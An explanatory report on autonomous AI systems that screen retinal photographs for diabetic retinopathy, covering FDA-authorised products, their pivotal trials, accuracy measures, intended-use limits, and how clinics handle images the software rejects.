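# Autonomous screening systems in real clinics and the limits that keep them safe

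## What an autonomous screening system decides

An autonomous screening system is software that reads a medical image and returns a result that a clinic acts on without a clinician reading the image first. Clinics have used such systems longest for diabetic retinopathy (DR), damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina and that can lead to blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, it was the first device on the US market to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or the result. It decides only whether the patient goes to an eye specialist or comes back for another test in a year.

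### Why people with diabetes need regular eye checks

High blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina, causing them to bulge and bleed. Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* that patients usually notice nothing at first, which is why US medical societies recommend an eye examination every year. Laser treatment and injections into the eye can halt or slow the disease. These treatments work best near its onset, according to *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, and sight already lost may not return, so patients who wait until their vision blurs will probably benefit less.

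There are far too few ophthalmologists to examine everyone with diabetes. According to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, about 589 million people had diabetes in 2024, roughly 30% of people with diabetes have diabetic retinopathy, and the world has some 233,000 ophthalmologists. That is one for every 2,500 people with diabetes, and ophthalmologists also have other patients to treat. Most practise in high-income countries, while about 80% of people with diabetes live elsewhere.

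England got around the shortage by having trained graders read retinal photographs. Its national programme began in 2003 and was screening 2.2 million people a year by 2017–18. By 2009–10, DR was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults in England, for the first time in at least five decades. Better diabetes care may be part of the reason.

The United States has no such programme. According to the 2026 trials paper *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, about 40 million Americans need the yearly exam and more than half of patients miss it. Estimates vary by population. Huang and colleagues cite attendance of 50–60% among people on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, and 30–40% in smaller health systems and low-income city populations. Part of the problem is that patients have to go to a second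 appointment. One patient told KFF Health News that he took a bus to the specialist, had drops put in his eyes and waited a week for the result. With an AI system at his own clinic, the exam took minutes.

### One visit

Suppose a woman with type 2 diabetes and no known eye disease has a routine check at a primary care clinic that has IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. A medical assistant uses a retinal camera to take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, the part of the retina that handles fine detail. The assistant needs no background in eye care. In the trial that supported IDx-DR's 2018 authorisation, the operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training, according to the FDA summary that Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces.

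A program on the clinic's computer sends the four photographs to the company's server, where software checks their quality and looks for disease. If the photographs are too poor, the assistant gets advice on what went wrong and tries again. Some clinics widen the pupil with drops before the retry, which is called reflex dilation.

Once the images pass, the clinic receives one of two reports. According to the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), a positive report reads "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional", and a negative one ends with "rescreen in 12 months". The primary care clinician, who has no training in reading retinas, relays the result.

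In the trial, "more than mild" meant diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the macula, or level 35 or above on a standard severity scale from an older treatment study, the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS). A patient can therefore correctly test negative despite a few early signs of disease in the retina. Doctors call disease serious enough to need a specialist "referable DR", and programmes set that threshold differently.

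When the system cannot get good enough photographs, it abstains, meaning it gives no result. An abstention is itself a warning sign. According to the FDA's labelling for IDx-DR, a patient who gets no result even with dilated pupils may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract, and should see an eye care provider. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes a pathway at Johns Hopkins that refers patients with a non-diagnostic result as well as those with a positive one.

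### How often the result is right

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. Both describe groups defined by the true state of the eye, but a clinician reading the report has only the test result. To judge how likely that result is to be right, the clinician needs the predictive values. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not.

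Predictive values change with prevalence, the share of people screened who have the disease. When the same software is used in a clinic where DR is rare, more of its referrals will be false alarms than in a clinic where DR is common. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) gives positive predictive values between 12% and 51% at typical screening prevalences of 10–15%, so over nearly all of that range, most flagged patients do not have the disease.

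An ungradable image is one too poor to read, and it matters whether human graders or the software judged it so. In the IDx-DR trial, expert human graders could not analyse the exams of 40 participants, and the software returned an insufficient-quality result or no output for another 33. The sensitivity and specificity figures cover only the remaining 819 participants, but a clinic cannot exclude patients from its own results this way.

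### Advice, sorting and results that stand alone

Programs that read the same kind of image can differ widely in how much they are allowed to decide. Most programs for age-related macular degeneration, another disease of the retina, are only advisory. A clinician reviews the output at each step and can overrule it. Hanhart and colleagues argue that even advisory software changes the doctor's job from interpreting the scan to checking the software's interpretation.

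Large screening programmes can use software to sort images before human graders see them. An English evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes, summarised in the Retinal Physician review, tested replacing the first human grader with software. Every positive case and a random 10% of the negatives still went to a person. Scotland adopted automated sorting in 2011 and Singapore runs a semi-automated version nationally, but few other programmes have followed.

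No human grader reviews the results from LumineticsCore and its competitors. Both positive and negative results take effect as soon as the report arrives.

A system used to sort patients can also make decisions on its own. Under the English model, a patient whose negative result falls outside the 10% sample goes home on the software's reading alone, which is an autonomous decision. Such decisions could be common, since the review estimates that the best of eight systems in a later English comparison would take about 1.7 million of the 2.2 million yearly encounters out of the queue for human reading. The programme adds a second reading of the positives and an ongoing check on a sample of the negatives.

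### What a negative result does

A specialist corrects a wrong referral by examining the patient and finding nothing that needs treatment, though the patient loses an afternoon and perhaps some sleep. If the system wrongly decides not to refer, the patient sees no one who could catch the mistake. Hanhart and colleagues estimate that people with negative results may make up 85–90% of those screened, and the retinal specialist never sees them. They note that breast screening is somewhat similar, except that a radiologist reads the image.

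The disease causes no symptoms that the patient would notice, so the error can go undetected for a year. It may go undetected for longer if the patient does not return after a "rescreen in 12 months" result, and US attendance figures suggest that many will not.

A patient who hears that the eye test was fine may also assume that it ruled out diseases the system doesn't check for. IDx-DR looks only for diabetic retinopathy. People with diabetes may have a higher risk of glaucoma, and the FDA requires the company to warn users that the software does not screen for it.

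The harm from a missed case depends on what care the patient would otherwise have had. A patient who gets a false negative after ten years without an eye exam is roughly where she was before, apart from the false reassurance. A patient who used to see an ophthalmologist every year and now has the photograph instead is worse off than before. Hanhart and colleagues make the same distinction between groups of patients, suggesting that screening by software may open access for people who had none but may weaken care for people who already had it. The same miss rate can therefore be acceptable in one clinic and too high in another.

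### The authorised systems and how much clinics use them

Four companies have FDA authorisation for software of this kind. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight decisions in the category, half of them for updates or new versions of systems already on the market. The FDA cleared the newest entrant, iPredict-DR, on 2 July 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

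| System | Maker | First authorised | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) | Digital Diagnostics | April 2018 | Topcon NW400 |
| EyeArt | Eyenuk | August 2020 | Two Canon CR-2 models at first clearance |
| AEYE-DS | AEYE Health | November 2022 | A tabletop camera, later also the handheld Optomed Aurora |
| iPredict-DR | iHealthScreen | July 2026 | iCare DRSPlus |

The systems are closely similar, partly because a manufacturer can get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. iPredict-DR was compared with IDx-DR and has the same indication except for the camera. EyeArt, however, also reports vision-threatening disease as a separate finding, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening system*. Eyewire's *FDA clears AEYE Health's autonomous AI for portable diabetic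 retinopathy screening* reports that AEYE-DS needs only one image per eye. Operator training for iPredict-DR is limited to half an hour, according to FDA documents reproduced by Innolitics.

The FDA describes iPredict-DR as detecting "more than mild" retinopathy, so a patient with mild disease should get a negative result. Fierce Biotech's *iHealthScreen garners FDA nod* incorrectly described the product as detecting mild retinopathy.

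Autonomous eye exams have rarely been used. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports that Shah and colleagues searched the records of 62 US healthcare organisations for the exams' billing code. Between 2021 and 2023 they found 3,440 patients, or 0.09% of those with diabetes. The rate barely changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023. The database is not a national sample, and the count ends before the handheld clearance of 2024. Still, in December 2025 Eyes On Eyecare (2025) described uptake as minimal and put the typical US payment at about $40 an exam.

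The companies report many customers, but their systems could still reach only a small share of the people who need an exam. Digital Diagnostics reports that more than 1,000 clinics use its system, according to Hanhart and colleagues, and AEYE Health told Eyewire that dozens of hospitals and health systems use its product. Harvard Public Health reports that one early adopter, Tarzana Treatment Centers, did about 700 exams in a year across all its clinics. Even if each of the 1,000 clinics did that many, together they would reach less than 2% of the Americans who need an exam.

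### Bounded autonomy

These systems have what can be called bounded autonomy, meaning they can act without human review within fixed limits on the question, patients, inputs and actions. The intended use, the regulator's statement of who and what the device is for, sets many of these limits. IDx-DR checks whether adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy (DR) have more than mild DR, and its images must come from one model of camera. It chooses only between referral and routine re-screening and does not decide treatment. It can also withhold a result when the images are poor. The maker, IDx, cannot freely change the product and had to give the FDA a protocol setting out how large a software change would require a new submission.

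Other limits depend on the clinic and its contract with the vendor. A clinic can pay for human overread, in which a clinician or trained grader reads some of the images that the software has judged or rejected. It can also test the software's accuracy on its own patients before relying on the results, and audit the results afterwards. The contract sets who is liable for a missed case. Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for diagnostic errors, which Hanhart and colleagues call exceptional because most AI vendors leave that liability with the physician.

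## What the approval trials showed, and under what conditions

The FDA authorised IDx-DR mainly because of one trial, which ran at ten US primary care sites from January to July 2017. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported a sensitivity of 87.2%, a specificity of 90.7% and usable images from 96.1% of patients. The trial enrolled 900 people, but each of these percentages describes a smaller group, so a clinic has to work out who was left out of each one to know what to expect from the software.

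### How the IDx-DR trial worked

The trial enrolled adults with diabetes who had no eye symptoms and no diagnosis of DR. It excluded people with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, a known serious retinal disease such as a blocked retinal vein, or previous laser treatment, injections or surgery on the retina. IDx paid for the trial. To keep the company away from the results, an outside contractor locked the software before enrolment began and held the images until the data were final.

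Measuring sensitivity requires many people who have the disease, so partway through the trial the sites began to seek out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, a practice called enrichment. This brought in 101 of the 198 people with more than mild DR in the final figures.

Existing clinic staff took the photographs. If the software rejected them, the operator could make up to three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with drops and make three more. About 65% of patients needed only one set of four photographs, but 23.6% needed the drops before the software gave a result.

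A certified eye photographer then photographed every patient's eyes again, with the pupils dilated and a different camera. These photographs were in stereo and covered more than twice as much of the retina as the ones the software analysed. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the thickness of the retina and so shows swelling. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's output. The trial treated their grade as the true answer, or reference standard.

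This design made it harder for the software to achieve high sensitivity, because some of the disease the readers saw may have been outside the photographs it received. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, where the experts graded the same images as the software. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial to the stricter reference standard, the novice photographers and the less selected patients. Sensitivity on a laboratory dataset is therefore a poor guide to sensitivity in a clinic.

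The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild DR and cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The published figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model, and the specificity includes a correction for enrichment. The software flagged everyone at level 43 or above on the ETDRS severity scale, so the retinopathy it missed was mostly near the cut-off of level 35. It did worse on macular edema. When the OCT scans count towards the diagnosis, 51 people had disease that threatened their sight, and the software missed four.

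The estimated sensitivity was above the target of 85%, as Abràmoff and colleagues say, but they formally tested only whether the true value was above 75%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be a little below 85%.

### Who the percentages leave out

Sensitivity and specificity exclude 73 of the 892 people who finished the trial, because 40 had no reference grade and another 33 had no software result. (The FDA's summary, as reproduced by Innolitics, in places gives these counts as 35 and 38.) The 96.1% figure for usable images is 819 out of 852, so it also excludes the 40 people without a reference grade. Of everyone who finished, 92% had both a grade and a result.

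Nearly half of the people missing from the accuracy figures had a cloudy lens or one that the graders could not assess, compared with a tenth of those included. Only 85 of the 120 people with such lenses (71%) were included. The missing people were also more often 65 or older (48% against 31%) and more often Black (47% against 28%), although the paper reports no significant difference in race or average age. A clinic with many older patients should probably expect a smaller share of usable images than the trial got.

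The software rejected the photographs of 33 people, 10 of whom had more than mild DR. If a clinic treats rejected exams as negative, the software catches 173 of the 208 people with more than mild DR, or 83%. If the clinic instead refers every patient with a rejected exam to a specialist, 183 of the 208 reach one, or 88%.

Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that the software's sensitivity would be 80.7% in the worst case, where it was wrong about all 40 people without a reference grade.

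The predictive values need the most care because enrichment raised the prevalence. In the trial, 73% of flagged people had more than mild DR and 96% of cleared people did not, so about one in 23 cleared people had disease that the test was supposed to find. Among the 500 people enrolled without enrichment, about 19% had more than mild DR, compared with 24% overall. In a clinic where the prevalence is 10%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 51%.

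### The EyeArt and AEYE-DS trials

*Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021) reports the EyeArt trial, which ran at 15 primary care and eye care sites in 2017 and 2018. On photographs taken without dilating drops, EyeArt had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 85.0% for more than mild diabetic retinopathy.

Those figures are for individual eyes, but clinics refer patients. EyeArt gives a result for each eye and one recommendation for the patient, according to *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. A person with two healthy eyes therefore has two chances of a false alarm. If errors in the two eyes were independent, a specificity of 85% per eye would give 28% of healthy people at least one false alarm. Errors probably tend to occur in both eyes together, so the real share should be lower, but it could still exceed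 15%.

The FDA's clearance analysis covered a narrower group than the journal article did. According to the summary in Innolitics' *EyeArt*, it excluded 122 people from retina specialists' practices and 96 with a recorded history of DR, among others, leaving 655 of the 942 who had consented. Only 45 of these had enrolled consecutively at primary care sites without enrichment, and they are the group most like an ordinary clinic's patients. EyeArt flagged all 11 diseased eyes in this group, but with so few eyes the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 74% to 100%. In the larger primary care group, where sites could favour high-risk patients, it flagged 92 of 99 diseased eyes.

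AEYE Health published its trials in August 2026, well after the FDA's decisions. The title of *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* refers to over 1,200 patients in three studies, but the second study re-photographed 317 people from the first with a handheld camera, so the number of different people is closer to 900. In the first study, which used a tabletop camera, AEYE-DS flagged 53 of 57 people with the disease and cleared 370 of 405 without it, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. These results cover 462 (87%) of the 531 people enrolled. Image quality explains very few of the 69 missing results, since the software could read more than 99% of the exams that the study counted when measuring readability.

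| Trial | Enrolled or screened | People in the accuracy figures | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | Result without drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900 | 819 | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | 90.7% | 76% of patients |
| EyeArt | 942 | Up to 893, counted by eye | 95.5% (92.4–98.5%) | 85.0% | 87% of eyes |
| AEYE-DS, tabletop camera | 531 | 462 | 93.0% (83.3–97.2%) | 91.4% | 88% of patients |
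| AEYE-DS, handheld camera (2023) | 365 | Up to 362 | 93% (80–97%) | 89% | 90% of patients |

AEYE Health's paper, co-written by company staff, presents AEYE-DS as more accurate than IDx-DR on the same camera. The evidence for that is weak, because the two trials tested different patients and the confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap. Three more missed patients would have lowered AEYE-DS's sensitivity to 88%.

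A system that misses one case in eight is not obviously worse than an ordinary eye exam. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. In a comparison of 521 patients by Lim and colleagues, which *Artificial intelligence-driven transformations in diabetes care* summarises, EyeArt had a sensitivity of 96% and the doctors 27%. The doctors raised far fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 99% against EyeArt's 88%. Part of the gap in sensitivity may come from the cut-off, because a reader studying photographs can find small lesions that a doctor might pass over or call mild. But some of the doctors also missed vision-threatening cases, all of which EyeArt detected.

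### What a clinic may lack

An ordinary clinic can buy the same software and camera used in a trial but still operate under different conditions. The table lists the conditions that seem most likely to differ, using IDx-DR as the example.

| Condition in the trial | Figure it supports | What may differ in a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Drops, and up to six attempts at the photographs | Usable images | Staff may have no drops or no time. Without drops, only about 76% of patients got a result |
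| Operators fresh from standard training | Usable images, sensitivity | Trained staff leave, and their replacements may learn on the job |
| Patients with no symptoms and no treated eyes | Sensitivity, specificity | The trial did not test the software on eyes with laser scars or past injections |
| Recruitment of high-risk patients | Positive predictive value, possibly sensitivity | Fewer patients have DR, and more of the cases may be mild |
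| A specialist grade for nearly every patient | Sensitivity, negative predictive value | Nobody re-examines patients with negative results, so the clinic cannot count its misses |
| One locked version of the software | All of them | The maker has since released newer versions |

Enrichment may inflate the sensitivity as well as the predictive value. Abràmoff and colleagues did not correct sensitivity for enrichment, because enrichment was meant to bring in more people with severe disease. The software found all the severe retinopathy but missed some cases nearer the cut-off, so its sensitivity could be lower in a clinic where most retinopathy is at an early stage.

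The use of dilating drops is disputed. Primary care staff gave them to almost a quarter of patients in the IDx-DR trial, and AEYE Health's own protocol used them for about a tenth. AEYE Health's paper nevertheless argues that only eye care providers can dilate pupils, so needing drops defeats the purpose of screening in primary care.

### Intended use as a safety limit

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new category, the retinal diagnostic software device, with special controls that every later product in the category must meet. The controls, set out in full in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, require a maker to test the product under the conditions in which clinics will use it, report all four accuracy measures with confidence intervals, and show how much results vary with the operator and the camera. The maker must also provide a training programme and test whether it works.

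The controls set no minimum accuracy, so authorisation does not mean that a product has met a common accuracy standard. IDx's targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and AEYE Health's were 82% and 87%. EyeArt's were 90% and 82.5%, according to Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision threatening diabetic retinopathy*.

The intended use largely limits the software to patients like those on whom its maker tested it. The current US label for LumineticsCore, in Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, excludes most of the people the trial excluded. It also excludes pregnant patients, probably because DR can worsen quickly in pregnancy. A person with new floaters needs to see an eye doctor whatever the photographs show, and a negative result could delay that visit.

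Clinic staff have to enforce much of this limit. They need to ask about blurred vision and pregnancy before taking the retinal photograph, because it does not reveal either. They also need a record of earlier diagnoses. Once a specialist confirms DR, the patient no longer qualifies for LumineticsCore and has to have the next year's check elsewhere. EyeArt's indication is slightly wider and includes people already diagnosed with mild DR.

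Clearance also covers only specific cameras. AEYE Health needed another clearance in 2024 to add the handheld Aurora, and the FDA's *Indications for Use* for AEYE-DS now lists two cameras. If a clinic runs the software on another camera, no trial supports its results.

In the summary that Innolitics reproduces, the FDA accepts that a false negative may delay treatment, but notes that DR progresses slowly and that repeat screening gives further chances to find it. The agency also expects patients to keep seeing an eye doctor as usual, so that the yearly exam will catch some of the missed cases. That expectation is reasonable for patients who attend, but it is a weak point in the FDA's reasoning because the software is mainly meant for people who miss that exam.

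### What a negative result leaves open

A patient with a negative result may still have mild DR, more severe DR that the software missed, or a different eye disease. The IDx-DR trial gives only a rough idea of how often people with other eye diseases get a negative result, because it was not designed to measure this. The readers found an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of the nerve damage called glaucoma, in 11 of the 819 people. The software returned a negative result for six of them, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. Another 26 people had deposits or thinning of the kind seen in macular degeneration, and 13 of those got a negative result. It is unclear why the software flagged the others in both groups, who may also have had DR. The trial excluded people diagnosed with retinal vein occlusion, so it provides no estimate for that disease.

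The paper defends screening only for diabetic retinopathy (DR) because there is good evidence for DR screening but not for glaucoma or macular degeneration screening. Regulators elsewhere have allowed broader screening. The Oslo study *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* notes that EyeArt's European marking also covers macular degeneration and glaucomatous nerve damage. A negative result from a product with the same name can therefore mean different things in Norway and the United States.

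Clinic staff, like patients, can wrongly assume that a negative result means the eye is healthy. US quality measures reward clinics for completing the yearly diabetic eye exam. Once staff record the software's result as that year's exam, they may have no reminder to arrange a glaucoma check.

No study seems to have measured how often this happens. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists one adverse event report for the whole category, from 2025. The report is coded for glaucoma and raised eye pressure but gives no cause. It might concern a missed diagnosis or the drops, which can raise the pressure in some eyes. The lack of other reports is weak reassurance, because a patient whose glaucoma is found years later may never connect it with a photograph taken at the doctor's office.

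The FDA's main protection here is a warning on the label, which patients are unlikely to read. A clinic could do more by having staff tell patients, for example, "We found no sign of diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist now. This test does not check for glaucoma or other eye problems."

### Questions for a buyer

Readers can answer most of these questions from the trial paper and the FDA summary. The vendor should be able to answer the rest.

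- How many people with the disease does the sensitivity rest on? With 57, each missed patient costs almost two percentage points.
- What happened to everyone who enrolled? Ask for the numbers at each stage, and recalculate the sensitivity with rejected exams as misses.
- How did the trial find its patients? The most useful results come from people who enrolled consecutively in primary care. The buyer can then work out predictive values from the clinic's own prevalence.
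- How many of the missed cases threatened sight? Bair (2026), in *Targeting vision-threatening disease in EyeArt-based diabetic retinopathy screening*, argues that this should be the main measure, since preventing sight loss is the reason for screening. These cases are few, so the confidence intervals will be wide.
- Did the reference standard include OCT? In the IDx-DR trial, OCT showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people, and the expert readers had seen it in the photographs of only six. A trial without OCT may count some of these patients as healthy.
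- Does the result change when someone else takes the photograph? In small repeat studies, IDx-DR gave consistent results 99.6% of the time, AEYE-DS with the handheld camera agreed between operators 95% of the time, and EyeArt did so for 90% of eyes. The studies used different methods, so the figures are only roughly comparable.
- Is the product on sale the one in the trial? Check the software version, the camera and the number of photographs. With two images per eye instead of one, AEYE-DS caught one more of the 57 people with disease, but its specificity fell from 91.4% to 88.6%.

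## Getting usable images and handling those the system rejects

At Johns Hopkins Medicine, 123 of the 241 patients who took an autonomous eye exam between August 2020 and May 2021 got no result (Shou, 2024, *Risk Factors for Nondiagnostic Imaging in a Real-World Deployment of Artificial Intelligence*). Staff there did not yet routinely use dilating drops when photographs failed. In the IDx-DR trial, where staff could use drops and make six attempts, the software failed to give a result for about 4% of patients. A clinic needs a plan for rejected patients before it starts screening, because they may well outnumber the patients who test positive.

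### How a system abstains

These systems usually run a quality model first, which scores the photograph on factors such as focus, lighting and whether the right parts of the retina are in view. If the score falls below a threshold, the system abstains. Otherwise the photograph goes to a disease model, which has a separate threshold for calling a result positive.

Makers set different thresholds for image quality. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) describes RetCAD, a system on the European market that scores quality from 0 to 100. RetCAD recommends referral when the score is below 25 but, unlike IDx-DR, still reports a disease score. A Chinese system described in *Automatic detection of 39 fundus diseases and conditions in retinal photographs* returns a photograph for a retake only if it estimates the probability of blur to be at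 least 95%. In a test at seven hospitals and health centres, it sent back 1,362 of 7,529 photographs.

Coverage is the share of patients who get a result. A stricter quality threshold lowers coverage, but it usually also lowers the error rate among patients who do get a result, because the disease model makes more mistakes on poor photographs. Poschkamp and colleagues found that RetCAD's accuracy rose with the quality score. A vendor can therefore make either figure look better by letting the other get worse, so a buyer needs to see both.

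Even together, the two figures leave out what happens to the rejected patients. A patient with the disease can reach a specialist because the software flags her, or because it rejects her photographs and someone examines her anyway. The share of disease that a programme reaches is

(S × D₁ + E × D₂) ÷ (D₁ + D₂)

where S is the sensitivity among patients with a result, D₁ is the number of diseased patients with a result, D₂ is the number of diseased patients rejected, and E is the share of rejected patients who get an examination.

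Suppose a programme screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease. The software rejects the images of 200 patients, including 20 who have the disease, and has a sensitivity of 95% on the rest. On average, it flags 28.5 of the 30 diseased patients who get a result.

| Rejected patients who get an examination | Diseased patients reached | Share of all disease |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28.5 + 20 = 48.5 | 97% |
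| 36% | 28.5 + 7.2 = 35.7 | 71% |
| None | 28.5 | 57% |

The example assumes that every patient with a positive result sees a specialist, and that rejected patients with the disease are as likely to be examined as those without it. In all three rows, the vendor could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 95%. Perfect sensitivity would find only 1.5 more patients with the disease, whereas examining all the rejected patients instead of 36% of them would find 12.8 more.

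The best quality threshold therefore depends on how many rejected patients get a follow-up examination. Suppose a looser threshold let the software read the 200 poor exams, with a sensitivity of only 70% on them. It would flag 14 of the 20 diseased patients, and the programme would find 85% of the disease. Rejecting those patients would find less disease if 36% of them got an examination, but more if all of them did. As a rough rule, accepting poor photographs finds more disease when the software's sensitivity on them is higher than the share of rejected patients who get an examination.

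The rule ignores false alarms, which would also increase, and the false reassurance that comes with a missed case.

### A strict and a lenient system on the same photographs

Two studies at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, in north-eastern Germany, show how much the rejected patients can matter. Neither used dilating drops. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, also barred staff from retaking rejected photographs, to imitate a busy clinic. Of 875 inpatients, staff could not get photographs of 92 (10.5%), and the software rejected the photographs of another 228 (26.1%), so only 555 (63.4%) got a result.

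The European version of IDx-DR sorts patients into four grades, from no retinopathy to severe. Its grade matched an eye doctor's examination in 54.2% of the patients it could grade, but in only 34.2% of all patients examined. Exact agreement is a demanding test, since specialists often disagree about mild and moderate disease. Most of the errors were also in the safer direction, with the software overestimating the disease in 41.0% of gradable patients and underestimating it in 4.8%.

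Poschkamp and colleagues studied 1,716 patients at the same hospital, probably including most of the earlier group, and ran both IDx-DR and RetCAD on their photographs. An eye doctor examined every patient through dilated pupils and found more than mild DR in 313. In the last two rows of the table, every patient without a result is counted as referred.

| | IDx-DR | RetCAD, maker's setting | RetCAD, lower referral threshold |
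|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a result | 67% | 94% | 94% |
| Sensitivity among them | 90% | 70% | 94% |
| Specificity among them | 83% | 94% | 69% |
| Share of all disease the software flags | 53% | 60% | 80% |
| Share of all disease reached | 94% | About 75% | About 95% |
| Patients referred, of 1,716 | 900 | 369 | 766 |

Poschkamp and colleagues report that IDx-DR's sensitivity drops from 90% to 53% when the calculation includes patients without a result. The lower figure counts every diseased patient without a result as a miss, which assumes the clinic does nothing about rejected exams. If the clinic refers all patients with rejected exams, 94% of patients with the disease reach a specialist, which is higher than the software's own sensitivity, but more than half of all patients get a referral.

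RetCAD gave far more patients a result than IDx-DR did, but at the manufacturer's setting it missed 30% of the disease among them. Poschkamp and colleagues then lowered the disease score that triggers a referral to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 5. At that threshold, RetCAD would refer about as many patients with disease as IDx-DR, with 134 fewer referrals overall. A lenient quality check can therefore work if the disease model refers patients at a lower score. But this comparison probably overstates RetCAD's performance, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same patients on whom they tested it.

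IDx-DR was only slightly stricter than the doctors about image quality. An ophthalmologist could read the photographs of 71% of the patients, compared with 67% for the software. Most of the rejected photographs were of poor quality, so a more tolerant quality model would have added few usable ones.

Studies that leave out patients whose photographs were rejected tend to sound more reassuring. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, Riotto, Gasser and colleagues (2024) concluded that doctors in Lausanne could fully trust a negative result from IDx-DR because it had missed nobody. They had excluded 209 of the 1,350 patients because the software rejected their photographs. The programme had already excluded people with a lens or corneal defect that might spoil the photographs. Among the remaining 1,141 patients,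 the software flagged all 127 with any retinopathy. That is good evidence, but only four of the 127 had more than mild disease, too few to show that the software never misses a patient who needs a specialist.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Referring every patient whose images the system rejects looks safe in a table. Google tried this policy in Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and that an answer could take up to ten weeks. Google's software could in principle give one in under ten minutes.

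In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses who used the software at 11 clinics. Its makers had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to reject poor ones. The nurses worked fast, often in badly lit rooms, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their images.

The internet connection also caused delays. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

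At first, a rejected image led automatically to a referral. The patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses found this frustrating, especially when they thought the eye looked healthy. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs so the system would accept them. Editing is worrying because a photograph altered to pass the quality check may still be too poor for the disease model.

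During the study, the researchers changed the rule so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records and decided whether a referral was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This saved some patients an unnecessary trip, but it also meant relying again on remote specialists, whom the software was supposed to make less necessary.

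Google also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. That could work for deciding whether to retake a photograph, but it would be riskier for deciding who can go home, because referral depends on how severe the disease is. Beede and colleagues found that most of the nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy but not to grade it. One said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

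The nurses did see benefits. They could tell a patient about a positive result immediately, and some hoped the software would back up their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss. The fieldwork relied on observation and interviews, so it gives no estimate of how many rejected patients had the disease.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional retina specialists read every image as a safety measure, so the software was not working autonomously. For vision-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. Specificity was nearly the same, at 95.4% for the software and 95.5% for the specialists.

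In the study, 31.5% of patients got a referral. That figure combines referrals for retinopathy, macular edema, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it does not show how much of the specialists' extra work came from rejected photographs. The study also excluded patients if staff could not photograph their eyes at all.

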